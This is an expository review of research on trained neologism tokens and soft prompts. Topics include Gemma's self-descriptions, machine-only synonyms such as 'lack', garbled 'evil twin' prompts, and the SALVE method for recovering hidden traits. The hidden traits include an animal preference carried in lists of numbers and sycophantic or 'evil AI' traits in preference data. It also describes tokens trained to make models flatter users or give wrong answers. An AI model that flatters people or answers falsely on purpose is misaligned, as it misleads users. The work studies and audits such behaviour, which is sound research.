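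The token's label is another possible clue, since the published transcripts print names such as "~wrong" and "~flattery". Gemini would have needed no other evidence if it had seen those names, but it probably did not see them. Its instruction for refusal mentions a "neologism" placeholder, and its instruction for short answers mentions a provided word or placeholder, which suggests that the researchers had hidden the names.

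The in-context test, in which models learned a word from ten examples in the prompt, helps show whether Gemini could work out a concept from behavior alone. The table gives the share of the gap closed for each concept.

| Concept | Gemma | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Frequent "like" | 13% | 140% | 83% |
| Flattery | 30% | 109% | 107% |
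| Refusal | 67% | 110% | 109% |
| Wrong answers | 49% | 41% | 40% |
| Average | 46% | 96% | 86% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash, the model that wrote the condensed instructions, learned the "like" habit from ten pairs and overdid it. It got similar material from the questionnaire, with twelve replies that showed the behavior and a nearly parallel set that did not. A strong model could plausibly have inferred most of the concepts from that material even if every claim Gemma made about its token had been wrong.

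The comparison is not exact, because the in-context test measured whether Gemini could adopt a behavior, not whether it could write an instruction for it. The wrong-answers concept is the exception among the five. Gemini may have missed that the accepted answers were false, or it may have recognized this and avoided writing falsehoods. Its condensed instruction for that token also contains no request for false content, which fits better with Gemini having missed it.

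Gemma's 46% shows why the leak matters for claims about self-description. Given direct examples, Gemma was poor at picking up flattery (30%) and the "like" habit (13%). Where a condensed description of one of these tokens works better than that, the difference may come from Gemini's skill as a reader, or from the token itself, which summarizes 2,100 training pairs rather than ten.

The leak can't explain all of the answers. Gemma used several sentences to describe single-sentence answers, so those descriptions don't display the behavior. Its synonyms for long answers are right from the first word, "detailed", which it wrote before anything in its output could have revealed the concept.

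### How to separate the sources

The easiest check on the starting word would be to ask Gemma for synonyms of "single" and "accurate" with the questionnaire's own prompt. If Gemma answered "solitary, lone, isolated, alone" for "single", the "like" token's list would show no effect of training. Researchers could also save the token's embedding at intervals during training and ask the same question each time. The token is identical to the starting word at the first step, so any change in the answers would be due to training.

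A fuller experiment would train a token for every concept from several starting words and from a random vector. If the "like" token gave "exact" and "precise" when started from "accurate", its synonyms would depend on the starting word, and the present list would not be evidence about the concept. If the flattery token gave words of praise from every starting point, those words would reflect the concept. The experiment would need only modest compute. Park and colleagues needed about 50 minutes for each pass through their training data, with a 7-billion-parameter model on one inexpensive graphics processor. They already trained two concepts from the same starting word, but they did not train one concept from several starting words.

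The obvious way to deal with the leaked behavior is to remove "Give me a ~short answer" from the questions. The early experiment that produced "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence token did not have that sentence in its prompt, and its instruction to list ten synonyms did not mention answers. But the basic tokens work less well outside the sentence they were trained in, so a poor description might mean only that the token had lost its effect in the new question. Tokens trained on many phrasings would have less of this problem.

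Researchers could go further with a multiple-choice question, showing Gemma the seven original instructions in random order and asking it to reply with only the letter of the one that matches the token. A single-letter reply can't contain compliments or the word "like". Guessing would be right about 14% of the time, and asking the same question about the starting word would give a second baseline. The wrong-answer token would still be a problem, since a model that answers wrongly on purpose should pick the wrong letter.

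The summarizer, Gemini, needs a control. Human readers who don't know the concepts could cut each transcript down to the sentences that describe the token, paraphrase them to remove habits such as "like", and pass only those to Gemini. An equally informative test would do the reverse, giving Gemini a dozen of Gemma's ordinary answers to everyday questions, written with the token in the prompt, and no self-descriptions. If Gemini's instructions then scored as well as the published ones, self-verbalization would have added nothing that Gemini couldn't infer from Gemma's ordinary answers.

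No published study appears to have run these experiments on neologisms with the model's descriptions as the outcome, though several come close. *We're Talking Past Our Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the method to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and repeats its measurements with several random seeds, but does not compare starting words. The experimenters had to write the opening of Qwen's replies because the model otherwise often treated the new token as a typing error. They too had another model summarize the replies into one instruction.

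*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes the control that the questionnaire's results lack. The researchers asked their model to describe the objects it was detecting, had it condense the descriptions into one prompt, and then repeated the procedure without the trained vectors. The difference between the two scores shows how much the vectors contribute. The researchers also compared five starting points, but only by detection accuracy, so the effect of the starting point on the descriptions is unknown.

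Another way to avoid displayed behavior is not to question the affected model at all. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a translator model to turn a soft prompt (a sequence of trained vectors used in place of written text) into a description in ordinary language. When used as prompts, the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. Such a translator can make errors of its own, since it may learn which descriptions usually go with a type of task.

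*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) rules out most of the rival sources for the model's answers in a single experiment. The researchers told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on those sequences, starting from random numbers so that no starting word could influence the result. They put the vectors in place of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and asked the model to repeat its system prompt. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Of eight established prompt-search methods, each run 20 times, seven never named the animal and one named it in 7 runs. The training data contained only numbers, so neither a reader nor a summarizer could have guessed the animal from it.

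Because the model's unaided replies often fell back on a generic statement about being a helpful assistant, Hu and colleagues used a search. The model proposed one sentence at a time, and the procedure kept the candidates that best predicted the number sequences. This selection used only the numbers, so it could not favor an animal by name. It is harder to rule out that the model was acting on a fondness for the animal rather than describing the soft prompt. A soft prompt that makes a model fond of cats may lead it to mention cats in whatever it writes, including an invented system prompt, and the researchers counted a success whenever the text contained the animal's name. Asking the same model to repeat unrelated text, such as a weather report, would show whether cats turn up there too.

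## Odd synonyms that work on models

A description can work even when its origin is doubtful. Hewitt and colleagues arrived at this idea through a single word, "lack", which they first thought was a mistake.

### The case of "lack"

In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a token on single-sentence answers. They started it from a word with almost no meaning and used the simpler loss, which only makes the chosen responses more probable. When they asked Gemma to list ten synonyms for the token, it generated an explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", along with a pronunciation, "ti-ak-o-i". The synonyms it listed were "no", "lack", "absence", "negation", "denial", the prefix "un-", "without", "not", "zero" and "void".

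Gemma invented the etymology, since the token has neither a spelling nor a history. The list is still coherent because Gemma wrote the false definition first and then found words to fit it. A word like "lack" is an obvious continuation after "not" or "without", so the token itself may explain only why Gemma began with negation. The token also wasn't shortening Gemma's reply, which listed ten items, commented on nearly all of them and ended with a follow-up question, so Gemma can't have got the idea of brevity from the length of its own answer.

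In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the first author recalls that the researchers had wanted a word like "short" or "concise" and counted "lack" as a negative result. They tried it anyway, adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. Gemma later gave seven synonyms for a second single-sentence token, and only "statement" (86%) and "assertion" (71%) closed more of the gap than "lack" had.

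"Lack" is not among those seven. The researchers trained the second token with a different loss and asked about it with a different prompt, but the two losses produce almost equally effective single-sentence tokens. Two tokens with nearly the same effect can therefore receive entirely different synonyms, so it is risky to treat any one list as the meaning the model has learned.

The word "lack" also worked on larger models. Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4 when the researchers asked for a "lack" answer. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma announced the recipe and continued: "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote four short sentences about dipping the ladyfingers, layering them with the cream, chilling the dish and adding cocoa. Gemini's version is a usable outline without quantities, but Gemma's is too sparse to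 follow.

Gemma's whole reply has 11 words but counts as six sentences if you go by full stops, so the sentence count understates how terse it is. The average of 15.8 also doesn't show how reliably the word works. It would be about the same if "lack" had no effect on a third of the questions and cut the other answers to two sentences.

According to the blog post, Gemma sounds less terse when asked explicitly for a single-sentence answer than when prompted with "lack" or the token. The first author concludes that "lack" describes the token better than "single-sentence" does. This is plausible, because the training examples were sentences without commentary, and a token trained on them may produce answers that are curt as well as short. But the post gives examples and does not measure tone. The plain English request would probably do better than "lack" if judged by sentence count alone.

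### What counts as a machine-only synonym

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. By their definition, such a word must come from the model's own description of a token, produce the token's behavior when it replaces the token in a prompt, and seem odd or unrelated to people. They set no minimum score for the effect and used their own judgment of what people find odd. The table applies the definition to "lack" and four words from the later study. The score for "lack" comes from the published averages, and the later study reported the other four.

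| Word | Token's concept | Default | With the word | Training examples | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lack | single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 15.8 | 1.2 | 65% |
| identical | short | 787.1 words | 380.7 | 90.1 | 58% |
| nonfunctional | refusal | grade 1.3 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 44% |
| unrivaled | flattery | grade 1.6 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 25% |
| tiny | wrong answers | grade 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 24% |

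"Unrivaled" is the researchers' own example of a machine-only synonym, but it is a weak one. It raised the flattery grade to only 3.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for the token. It is also related to flattery, since it is a term of high praise, and a person asked for "an unrivaled answer" might well write something gushing. It is still an odd synonym because it praises the answer rather than the user.

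Hewitt and colleagues call "nonfunctional" intuitive, so it doesn't count as an odd synonym. In their text, it closes 45.9% of the gap for incorrect answers, but their tables list it under refusal with 44%. The raw grades support the tables. The connection to refusal is easy to see, since a refusal is an answer that doesn't do its job.

The word "tiny" may produce a different behavior from the token. The token makes Gemma give false answers, while a request for a tiny answer presumably makes Gemma give a short one, which a grader looking for flaws could mark down for what it omits. Such omissions alone could explain the low average grade of 2.8. Checking the length of the answers would help settle this, but the study reports only the grades.

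That leaves "identical" as the best case among the later synonyms, with a score of 57% in one of the study's tables and 58% in another. The word's ordinary meaning has nothing to do with length, yet it halved the length of Gemma's answers. The same prompt frame with "corresponding" closed 31% of the gap, so some of the effect is not specific to "identical". The rest could arise because "identical" doesn't specify what the answer should be identical to, and a model that asks for clarification writes very little. The published data contain only word counts for this synonym, so it isn't clear whether Gemma did that.

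Calling these words synonyms is a stronger claim than the experiments tested. Synonyms can usually replace each other in many sentences, as "brief" and "short" can in "a brief visit" and "keep it brief". Park and colleagues describe machine-only synonyms as "internally consistent for the model", but the published scores all come from one sentence, "Give me a … answer". The scores show that a word works in that position, but not that it shares a meaning with the token.

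### Ordinary English, odd requests or a meaning of the models' own

Perhaps "lack" means something like "terse" to language models but not to people. If so, Gemma should understand it that way in other contexts. A "lack poem" should be short, "not a lack answer" should be long, and Gemma should be able to explain the request if asked. If other words on its list also produce brief replies, as in "an absence answer" or "a void answer", the effect comes from the ordinary idea of absence, not from "lack" in particular.

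People may also understand the request better than the researchers assumed. A lack is a shortage, and someone who has to write "a lack answer" might reasonably write a sparse one. Gemma's tiramisu recipe lacks eggs, sugar, quantities and nearly all the steps. On this reading, using the noun "lack" as an adjective is odd grammar, but the word keeps its normal meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues report no test on people, so the claim that humans don't share this meaning of "lack" rests on their own impression. They were sure at first that the word was wrong, but they were judging whether it is a synonym for "short" or "single-sentence", and most English speakers would agree that it isn't. Gemma instead had to respond to a request containing the word. A fair comparison would give people the same task. Volunteers could answer everyday questions that end with "Give me a lack answer", and researchers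 could count their sentences. Alternatively, volunteers could guess which of the seven concepts the request is most likely to produce. They would have to guess before seeing any results, because reading "lack" as "scanty" seems obvious once one knows what happened.

A simpler possibility is that unusual requests in general make Gemma write less. Its default answers are very long, and asking for any particular type of answer could be enough to suppress the usual headings and lists. Six of the seven synonyms for the later single-sentence token reduced the number of sentences, including "citation" (to 37.1) and "verbatim" (to 29.3). The seventh, "record", scored 0%, which counts against a general tendency.

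"Record" is only one word, and it may be a poor control. "A record answer" can suggest a record-breaking answer or a thorough written record, and either meaning might lengthen answers enough to hide a general tendency for inserted nouns to shorten them. A proper control would try a hundred random nouns in the same sentence and compare the results with those for "lack". The average of 15.8 sentences for "lack" would be remarkable if most nouns left Gemma's answers above 35 sentences, but not if "table" and "river" also cut them to about 20.

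For "lack", the ordinary reading seems the most likely of these. It explains why the word reduces the answer to fragments, and it requires only that models tolerate bad grammar, as they do with "Give me a statement answer".

### Strange prompts that work

Models often respond sensibly to text that people find strange, and researchers had studied this well before the experiment with "lack". Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect as ordinary ones. They took a prompt such as "Describe the star formation process", had the model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to it, and looked for another sequence of tokens that made those responses as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference between the original prompt *p*\* and the substitute *p* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

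$$
d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]
$$

Here *d* is a response the model writes to the original prompt, and *P*(*d* | *p*) is the probability that the model writes the same response to the substitute. The value is 0 if the two prompts have exactly the same effect, and it grows as responses to the original become less probable under the substitute.

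For the question about stars, the search found a string with a divergence of 4.4 that includes "Produ", "bund", "cation of stars" and "efect". Given only the 100 responses, GPT-4 guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This is a good paraphrase, but its divergence was 16.3. Across 100 prompts, the best versions of the search beat GPT-4's guess more than nine times out of ten. This resembles the claim that "lack" fits the token better than "single-sentence" does. In both cases, the text that people would call the better description has less of the right effect. However, the comparison favored the garbled prompts, because the search directly optimized divergence and GPT-4 did not.

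The same measure could test the remark about tone without requiring a definition of "terse". Researchers would collect Gemma's answers to prompts containing the token, then calculate the probability Gemma assigns to them after "Give me a lack answer" and after "Give me a single-sentence answer". If the probability were higher with "lack", then "lack" would be the closer match in tone, wording and length combined.

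Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, asked whether garbled text can carry information as well as trigger a behavior. Their search looked for a string *x* that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would translate back into an ordinary sentence *S*:

$$
S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)
$$

The sums run over the models *M* and several versions *t* of the translation task. The search started with the words of *S* in random order, mixed with exclamation marks, and replaced one token at a time. One result, for a problem about a girl collecting starfish, still contains "starfish", "seastar", "collected" and most of the numbers, among fragments of code and unrelated words.

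Duan and colleagues then gave models the garbled text and asked normal questions about it. One set of texts was about invented entities, so models could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table shows the average share of correct answers for five models that were not used in the search.

| Text given to the model | Questions on invented entities | Arithmetic problems |
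|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled text found by the search | 80% | 54% |

The middle row matters most for judging how strange this is, because models answered about half of the first set from shuffled words alone. An answer in that set counted as correct if it contained the expected keyword, which a model can sometimes copy from the shuffled words. The search added another 26 or 27 points, which a reader of the shuffled words would not predict. But Duan and colleagues found that the most influential tokens were mostly from the original sentence, and that the models' internal representation of the garbled text moved toward that of the original when the models reached the question. They acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep original words, and performance was much worse when they excluded those words from the search.

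Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, came to a similar conclusion by testing the individual tokens in such prompts. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and 208 machine-made prompts of ten tokens, each of which made the model write a particular sentence. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. They then replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common ones in turn. Some tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others behaved more like keywords. Only a few tokens could replace them, and these tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the output.

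Melamed and colleagues found that replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word harmed garbled prompts more than ordinary ones. They had expected the garbled prompts to contain a few important words among ignorable junk. The two findings are compatible, since a filler may need to be some kind of token but not any particular one, and the unknown-word marker is an unusual replacement.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested how well people can read these prompts. The four authors marked the tokens that looked important for the output. These tokens had a median of 2 possible replacements, compared with 15 for the rest, so the authors' intuitions were informative. But they could see the output while marking, which made the task easier, just as knowing Gemma's reply makes "lack" easier to explain.

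These results make the ordinary reading of "lack" more plausible. Models apparently pick out the meaningful words in a sequence and tolerate broken syntax around them. When Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same deletions to normal English prompts, they could remove 61% of the tokens on average without changing the output. A model that reads this way could take "lack" as a keyword and write an answer in which most things are missing.

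The comparison has limits, because the garbled prompts come from a search that kept whatever worked, while Gemma produced "lack" in reply to a question about meaning, and the word turned out to work. This is evidence for self-verbalization that the research on garbled prompts can't explain, but it rests on one successful word from a list of ten, and the researchers report no scores for the other nine.

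### From Gemma to Gemini

The learned token can't transfer to another model, because its embedding works only with Gemma's layers. The word "lack" can, so Gemini's short answers must come from what Gemini already associated with the word. Training the token therefore did not create the effect, and the effect isn't peculiar to one small model.

The transfer of "lack" between Gemma and Gemini doesn't show that its meaning is foreign to people. Both models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so if "a lack answer" suggests a scanty answer to an English speaker, both models should interpret it that way too. Hewitt and colleagues describe "lack" as a synonym for brevity that machines share and humans don't, but they tested only whether models share it, and only on Google's models. The blog post describes the effect more cautiously, as transferring "to some extent".

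Gemma and Gemini may behave similarly because Google makes both, and it presented the first Gemma models as based on the research and technology behind Gemini. Similar training data, or similar training in how to format answers, could lead both to abandon their usual layout when a request is unclear. The researchers did not report how Gemini responds to control words such as "record" or "accurate", so the drop from 37 sentences to 4 could be how it responds to any unclear request.

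Melamed and colleagues tested transfer more widely by giving 100 garbled prompts made for Vicuna-7B to models from several companies. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro received the top rating for 75 prompts, GPT-4 for 62, Claude 3 Sonnet for 54 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. Success on one model is therefore a poor guide to success on another. In a separate comparison of Pythia models, prompts made for larger models worked well on smaller ones, but prompts made for smaller models worked less well on larger ones. Yet "lack" transferred from a small model to much larger ones, which again suggests that a widely shared meaning of the word is responsible.

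Testing "lack" and a set of random nouns on human volunteers and on models from other companies would separate the explanations. If "lack" is read in its ordinary sense, both people and models should write less in response to it. If only Google's models write less, shared training is the likelier cause. If random nouns work as well as "lack", the word has no particular meaning in the request. The name "machine-only synonym" would fit best if models from many companies answered briefly and people did not.

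## Explanations of other learned tokens and prompts

Gemma wrote most of the descriptions discussed so far, and nearly all of them concern tokens trained by one method. Other groups have asked Mistral, Llama and Qwen models similar questions about vectors trained in quite different ways. Some of their experiments include comparisons that the Gemma study lacked, and one of these comparisons explains most of what looked like a success.

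### Two tokens in Mistral

Park and colleagues labeled their tokens for short answers and for child-friendly answers "~short" and "~kidmode". They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write rejected examples that were roughly the opposite of each concept, with 400 to 450 words for ~short and highly technical language for ~kidmode. The Gemma study used the model's ordinary answers as its rejected examples.

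They also measured how well the original English instructions work in the same model, which Hewitt and colleagues did not do for their seven concepts. The percentages show how much of the gap was closed.

| Token | Measure | Default | Examples | With the token | With the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ~short | words | 303.1 | 41.2 | 53.0 (95.5%) | 54.7 (94.8%) |
| ~kidmode | grade from 1 to 10 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 6.1 (69.2%) | 6.9 (85.7%) |

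For short answers, plain English and the token do equally well. For child-friendly answers, plain English does better, so a good description of the concept should score about 86%, while a faithful description of what the token does should score about 69%. Mistral's synonyms for both tokens, listed earlier, were mostly apt, but the paper's main text has no plug-in scores for them, so a request for "a childlike answer" might match the token or score well below it.

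Mistral also responded sensibly when the researchers modified the new word. Asked to explain natural language processing, it gave a simple definition for "a ~kidmode answer", a more technical one for "a not ~kidmode answer", and a long discussion with terms such as "named entity recognition" for "an anti-~kidmode answer". Park and colleagues conclude that the token marks a position on a scale instead of being simply on or off. The technical answers used as rejected examples may have helped, because training had already pushed Mistral away from them whenever the token appeared.

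### Mutexpoitary and Poornessily

When Park and colleagues asked Mistral what ~kidmode answers are, it sometimes used words that don't exist, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Mistral assembled each of these from several ordinary tokens. It explained "Poornessily" as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone", which accurately describes the concept.

Park and colleagues suggest that "Poornessily" might combine "poor", in the sense of unadorned, with an adverb ending. They offer no reading for "Mutexpoitary". With enough effort, one can find a meaning in most invented words, so Mistral's plain-English explanation is better evidence than the word itself that the model had learned something about the concept.

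They guess that this happened because Mistral was trying to write "~kidmode" itself. A person asked what a term means usually repeats the term at the start of the answer, and a model trained on human text will tend to do the same. Mistral had seen the token only in prompts, never in a response, so it had not been trained to write it. Training had also changed only 4,096 numbers, enough for the vector that represents the token when Mistral reads it. If Mistral uses a separate vector to choose which token to write, training left that one unchanged. Mistral may then have written fragments of ordinary words in place of the name.

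Unlike Gemma, Mistral was free to write its new token. But Gemma also made something up when asked about a token, giving a false Greek etymology in the "lack" experiment. A model may make something up whenever it has to refer to a word that it can read but not write, whether or not the token is blocked. Running the ~kidmode questions again with the token blocked would show whether the invented words disappear. The paper reports only that they appeared occasionally, without a count. It would also help to know whether the same words came up repeatedly, as they should if the embedding determined them.

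### Tokens trained on definitions

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct new words from texts about a concept, without any examples of a behavior. They replaced the concept's name with a new token throughout the text and trained only that token's embedding, to make the frozen model better at predicting the words around it. Because the training text describes the concept, asking the model what the token means partly tests whether it can recover what the text said.

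They compared a tower that Llama had already learned about with one that it couldn't have. For the Eiffel Tower, they used the whole Wikipedia article. For the "Austral Tower", a fictional landmark in Montevideo, they had a Claude model write a 35-page Wikipedia-style article, consistent with itself and with Uruguayan history. They then tested each token with ten prompts and judged the answers themselves. The table covers most of the prompts.

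| Request | Eiffel Tower token | Austral Tower token |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Correct | An invented builder with a plausible Uruguayan name |
| Where is it? | Correct | Montevideo, which is correct, with invented details |
| Summarize it | Accurate | A large tower in Montevideo, with a wrong height, date and architect |
| Make a joke about it | A joke about the tower's angle | Almost the same joke |
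| Name something that could compete with it | Well-known landmarks | A new, invented tower |
| Montevideo (or Paris) is to it as New York is to what? | The Statue of Liberty | The Statue of Liberty |

Llama could identify what kind of thing the Austral Tower was and roughly where it stood, but not the facts that set it apart from other towers. Even the location was unreliable. One prompt described a preference for visiting one of two towers and ended with "the one located in". Llama continued it with "New York", where neither tower stands. Buenos Aires ranked above Montevideo among the less likely continuations.

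The good answers about the Eiffel Tower probably owe little to what the embedding contains. Llama already had the facts in its frozen layers, and the token only had to identify the landmark, as Sastre and Rosá also conclude. Llama's accurate summary therefore does not prove that the embedding's 4,096 numbers store an encyclopedia article's worth of information. The analogy prompts are even weaker evidence, because the question about Montevideo names the city, and any token that means "famous landmark" would lead to the Statue of Liberty.

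This doesn't show that one vector is too small to hold new facts. Sastre and Rosá cite earlier work, including their own, in which a vector trained on a single text made a frozen model reproduce that text exactly. They trained the Austral token on a much longer article, cut into many pieces, and made only three passes over it. For their other concepts, they made at least 200 passes over much shorter texts. More training, or several tokens, might have preserved the architect's name.

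In their other two experiments, the researchers reversed plug-in evaluation by starting with a known description, training a token on it, and comparing prompts that used the token with prompts that used the description. One concept was hallucination, meaning fluent statements without a basis in fact. On 1,000 trivia questions, Llama received either an instruction not to generate the token's concept, or the full definitions with an instruction not to generate hallucinations.

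| Instruction | Correct | Made up | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| Avoid the token's concept | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| Definitions, then avoid hallucinations | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |

The last two rows are almost identical, so a plug-in score computed from these averages would be close to perfect. But the two prompts often led to different outcomes on the same question. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when two sets of results always match, was only 0.35. Some of the disagreement may come from a small model's sensitivity to wording, since the study doesn't report how well two paraphrases of one instruction agree. Still, Hewitt and colleagues compared only averages for their tokens and descriptions, so their results could hide a similar amount of disagreement.

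The other concept was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. The definitions made Llama recast much more often than the token did. When a learner's sentence contained an error, Llama recast it 94% of the time with the definitions in the prompt, 62% with the token and 17% with just the word "recasting". It also recast sentences that were already correct, 82% of the time with the definitions and 41% with the token. With the definitions, it asked the required follow-up question only 63% of the time, compared with 98% with the token. So even the text used to train a token can fail to reproduce the token's effect.

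### A hidden preference in lists of numbers

Hu and colleagues tried to recover a known instruction from data in which no reader could find it. They used subliminal learning, which Cloud and co-workers first demonstrated in 2025. A "teacher" model is given a trait, for example by a system prompt telling it to love cats, and then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. A "student" model trained on those answers may then name cats as its favorite animal, although the answers contain only numbers. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same model.

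The numbers can carry the preference because a system prompt slightly changes the probability of every token the teacher writes, including digits. One list reveals almost nothing, but across 10,000 lists the small changes add up to a statistical pattern that is more likely under the original system prompt than under other prompts. Hu and colleagues prove this for an idealized version of the data. Cloud and co-workers report that language models can't identify the animal by simply reading the numbers.

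Hu and colleagues made one such data set for each of four animals (cats, dogs, eagles and owls), with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher. SALVE, the search outlined earlier, has Qwen put a trained soft prompt into words one sentence at a time. The researchers start the reply with an opening quotation mark, and Qwen proposes 16 next sentences for each of four drafts. SALVE scores each of the 64 candidates by how well the draft with that sentence added, used as an ordinary system prompt, predicts 256 of the number lists. The four best become the new drafts. After 12 rounds, SALVE returns the best-scoring text from any round, even if it is unfinished.

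The table compares the results of using other texts as the system prompt. The "fit" column applies the gap-closed formula to the published loss on lists the search had not used, so an empty prompt scores 0% and the teacher's own prompt scores 100%. The next column shows how often Qwen named the animal when asked about its favorite, and the last shows how many of the 20 recovered texts contained the animal's name.

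| System prompt | Fit to the numbers | Names the animal as favorite | Texts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own prompt | 100% | 98% | n/a |
| None | 0% | 4% | n/a |
| Qwen's default prompt | 6% | 5% | n/a |
| SALVE | 76% | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| SALVE, complete replies instead of sentence-by-sentence search | 73% | 86% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model describe a soft prompt | 65% | 38% | 7 of 20 |
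| GBDA, a search for effective token strings | 63% | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| OPRO, in which another language model proposes prompts | −25% | 9% | 0 of 20 |

This is a harder test than the one used for Gemma's descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues scored each description on the behavior that the token had learned, whereas Hu and colleagues trained on numbers and checked the recovered text on questions about animals. GBDA's gibberish predicts the numbers almost as well as LARGO's readable text, but it barely changes which animal Qwen prefers. A string can therefore match a prompt's effect on the training data without matching its effect elsewhere, and a plug-in test limited to the trained behavior can't detect this.

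Sampling many complete replies and keeping the one that best predicted the numbers worked as often here as the sentence-by-sentence search, although Hu and colleagues found the search more useful in harder settings. LARGO instead uses each description as the starting point for a new soft prompt.

### Why the first answer is often generic

The paper's main text doesn't explain why Qwen's unaided replies so often amounted to "You are a helpful assistant" or a repetition of the request. One plausible reason is that a sentence about being a helpful assistant is a good guess at what almost any system prompt says, and 128 trained vectors that resemble no ordinary text may not be enough to change Qwen's answer. Qwen also has its own default system prompt, which may contribute.

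Other models fail in a similar way when researchers ask them directly what a learned token means. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a model asked about its trained vectors mostly described the blank space they had started from. In the LessWrong experiments, Qwen gave replies that treated the new token as a typo. In both cases, the model followed the easiest interpretation of the question instead of using whatever the vector had learned.

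Researchers can detect a generic answer because it predicts the number lists badly. Qwen's default prompt closes only 6% of the gap, so any candidate that mentions a love of cats should easily beat it. The selection can work even if the model gives an informative reply only some of the time, but not if it never gives one. It also depends on the researchers having the vectors' training data.

The same selection sometimes rejects the right answer. In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector, a vector added to the model's internal activity, instead of a written prompt. SALVE found the animal much less often. In about a third of all runs, the search generated a text that named the animal but selected one that didn't. A system prompt can't reproduce all of the steering vector's effect on the numbers, and a vaguer text may match more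 of that effect. Hu and colleagues compare this to lossy compression.

They also tested SALVE on ordinary preference data, which consist of pairs of better and worse responses. From 740,000 pairs, they selected 25,000 that a model favored more strongly when told to be extremely sycophantic, always agreeing with the user. They made a second selection with a prompt describing an evil AI. The selected pairs looked unrelated to either prompt. An auditor model then read the text that SALVE recovered and predicted how a model's behavior would have changed, and another model judged whether any prediction matched the hidden trait.

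For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three attempts scored highly, but other attempts failed completely. A text from Qwen for the sycophancy data scored 0 because it described a playful friend who uses short sentences and a lot of punctuation. The auditor gave full marks to a text from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that promises only compliments and then warns that it is "very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such texts can contain invented content and reflect the model's own habits. As the warning about carbohydrates shows, a description can contain the hidden trait without being accurate as a whole.

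As a control, they ran SALVE on randomly chosen pairs, and the texts were almost always generic, with scores near zero. So the method doesn't produce descriptions of sycophancy or malice for every dataset. But a generic text such as "You are a helpful assistant" is hard to interpret in practice, because the data may contain nothing hidden or the model may have failed to describe what is hidden.

The recovered texts also don't describe what a student model will do. SALVE named the right animal from the numbers, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same numbers barely changed the preferences of two Llama students. The data did change their preferences when the researchers trained only the students' embeddings or added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompts.

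### A translator trained for the purpose

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text, instead of using the original model. To get many examples of soft prompts with known meanings, they took several hundred language tasks that came with written instructions and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on each. They then trained the translator to produce the instructions from the vectors. Finally, they gave it soft prompts for tasks it had not seen and used the text it produced as an ordinary prompt.

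The measure was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the wording and word order of an answer with those of a reference answer. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on average, and the translator's texts scored 0.22, or 32% of that. InSPEcT, an earlier method that inserts a soft prompt's internal activity into a question about its meaning, reached 13% of the soft prompts' score. Selection helped raise the translator's score, because the researchers sampled ten texts per task and kept whichever worked best on the training examples.

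Most of the loss behind the 32% figure comes from replacing vectors trained on 450 examples with a short instruction of any kind. Human-written instructions for these tasks also scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. On the new tasks, the translator's texts came close to the human instructions and matched or beat them about a quarter of the time. Much of what the vectors learned may be the exact form of the expected answers, which raises the ROUGE-L score but is seldom included in an instruction.

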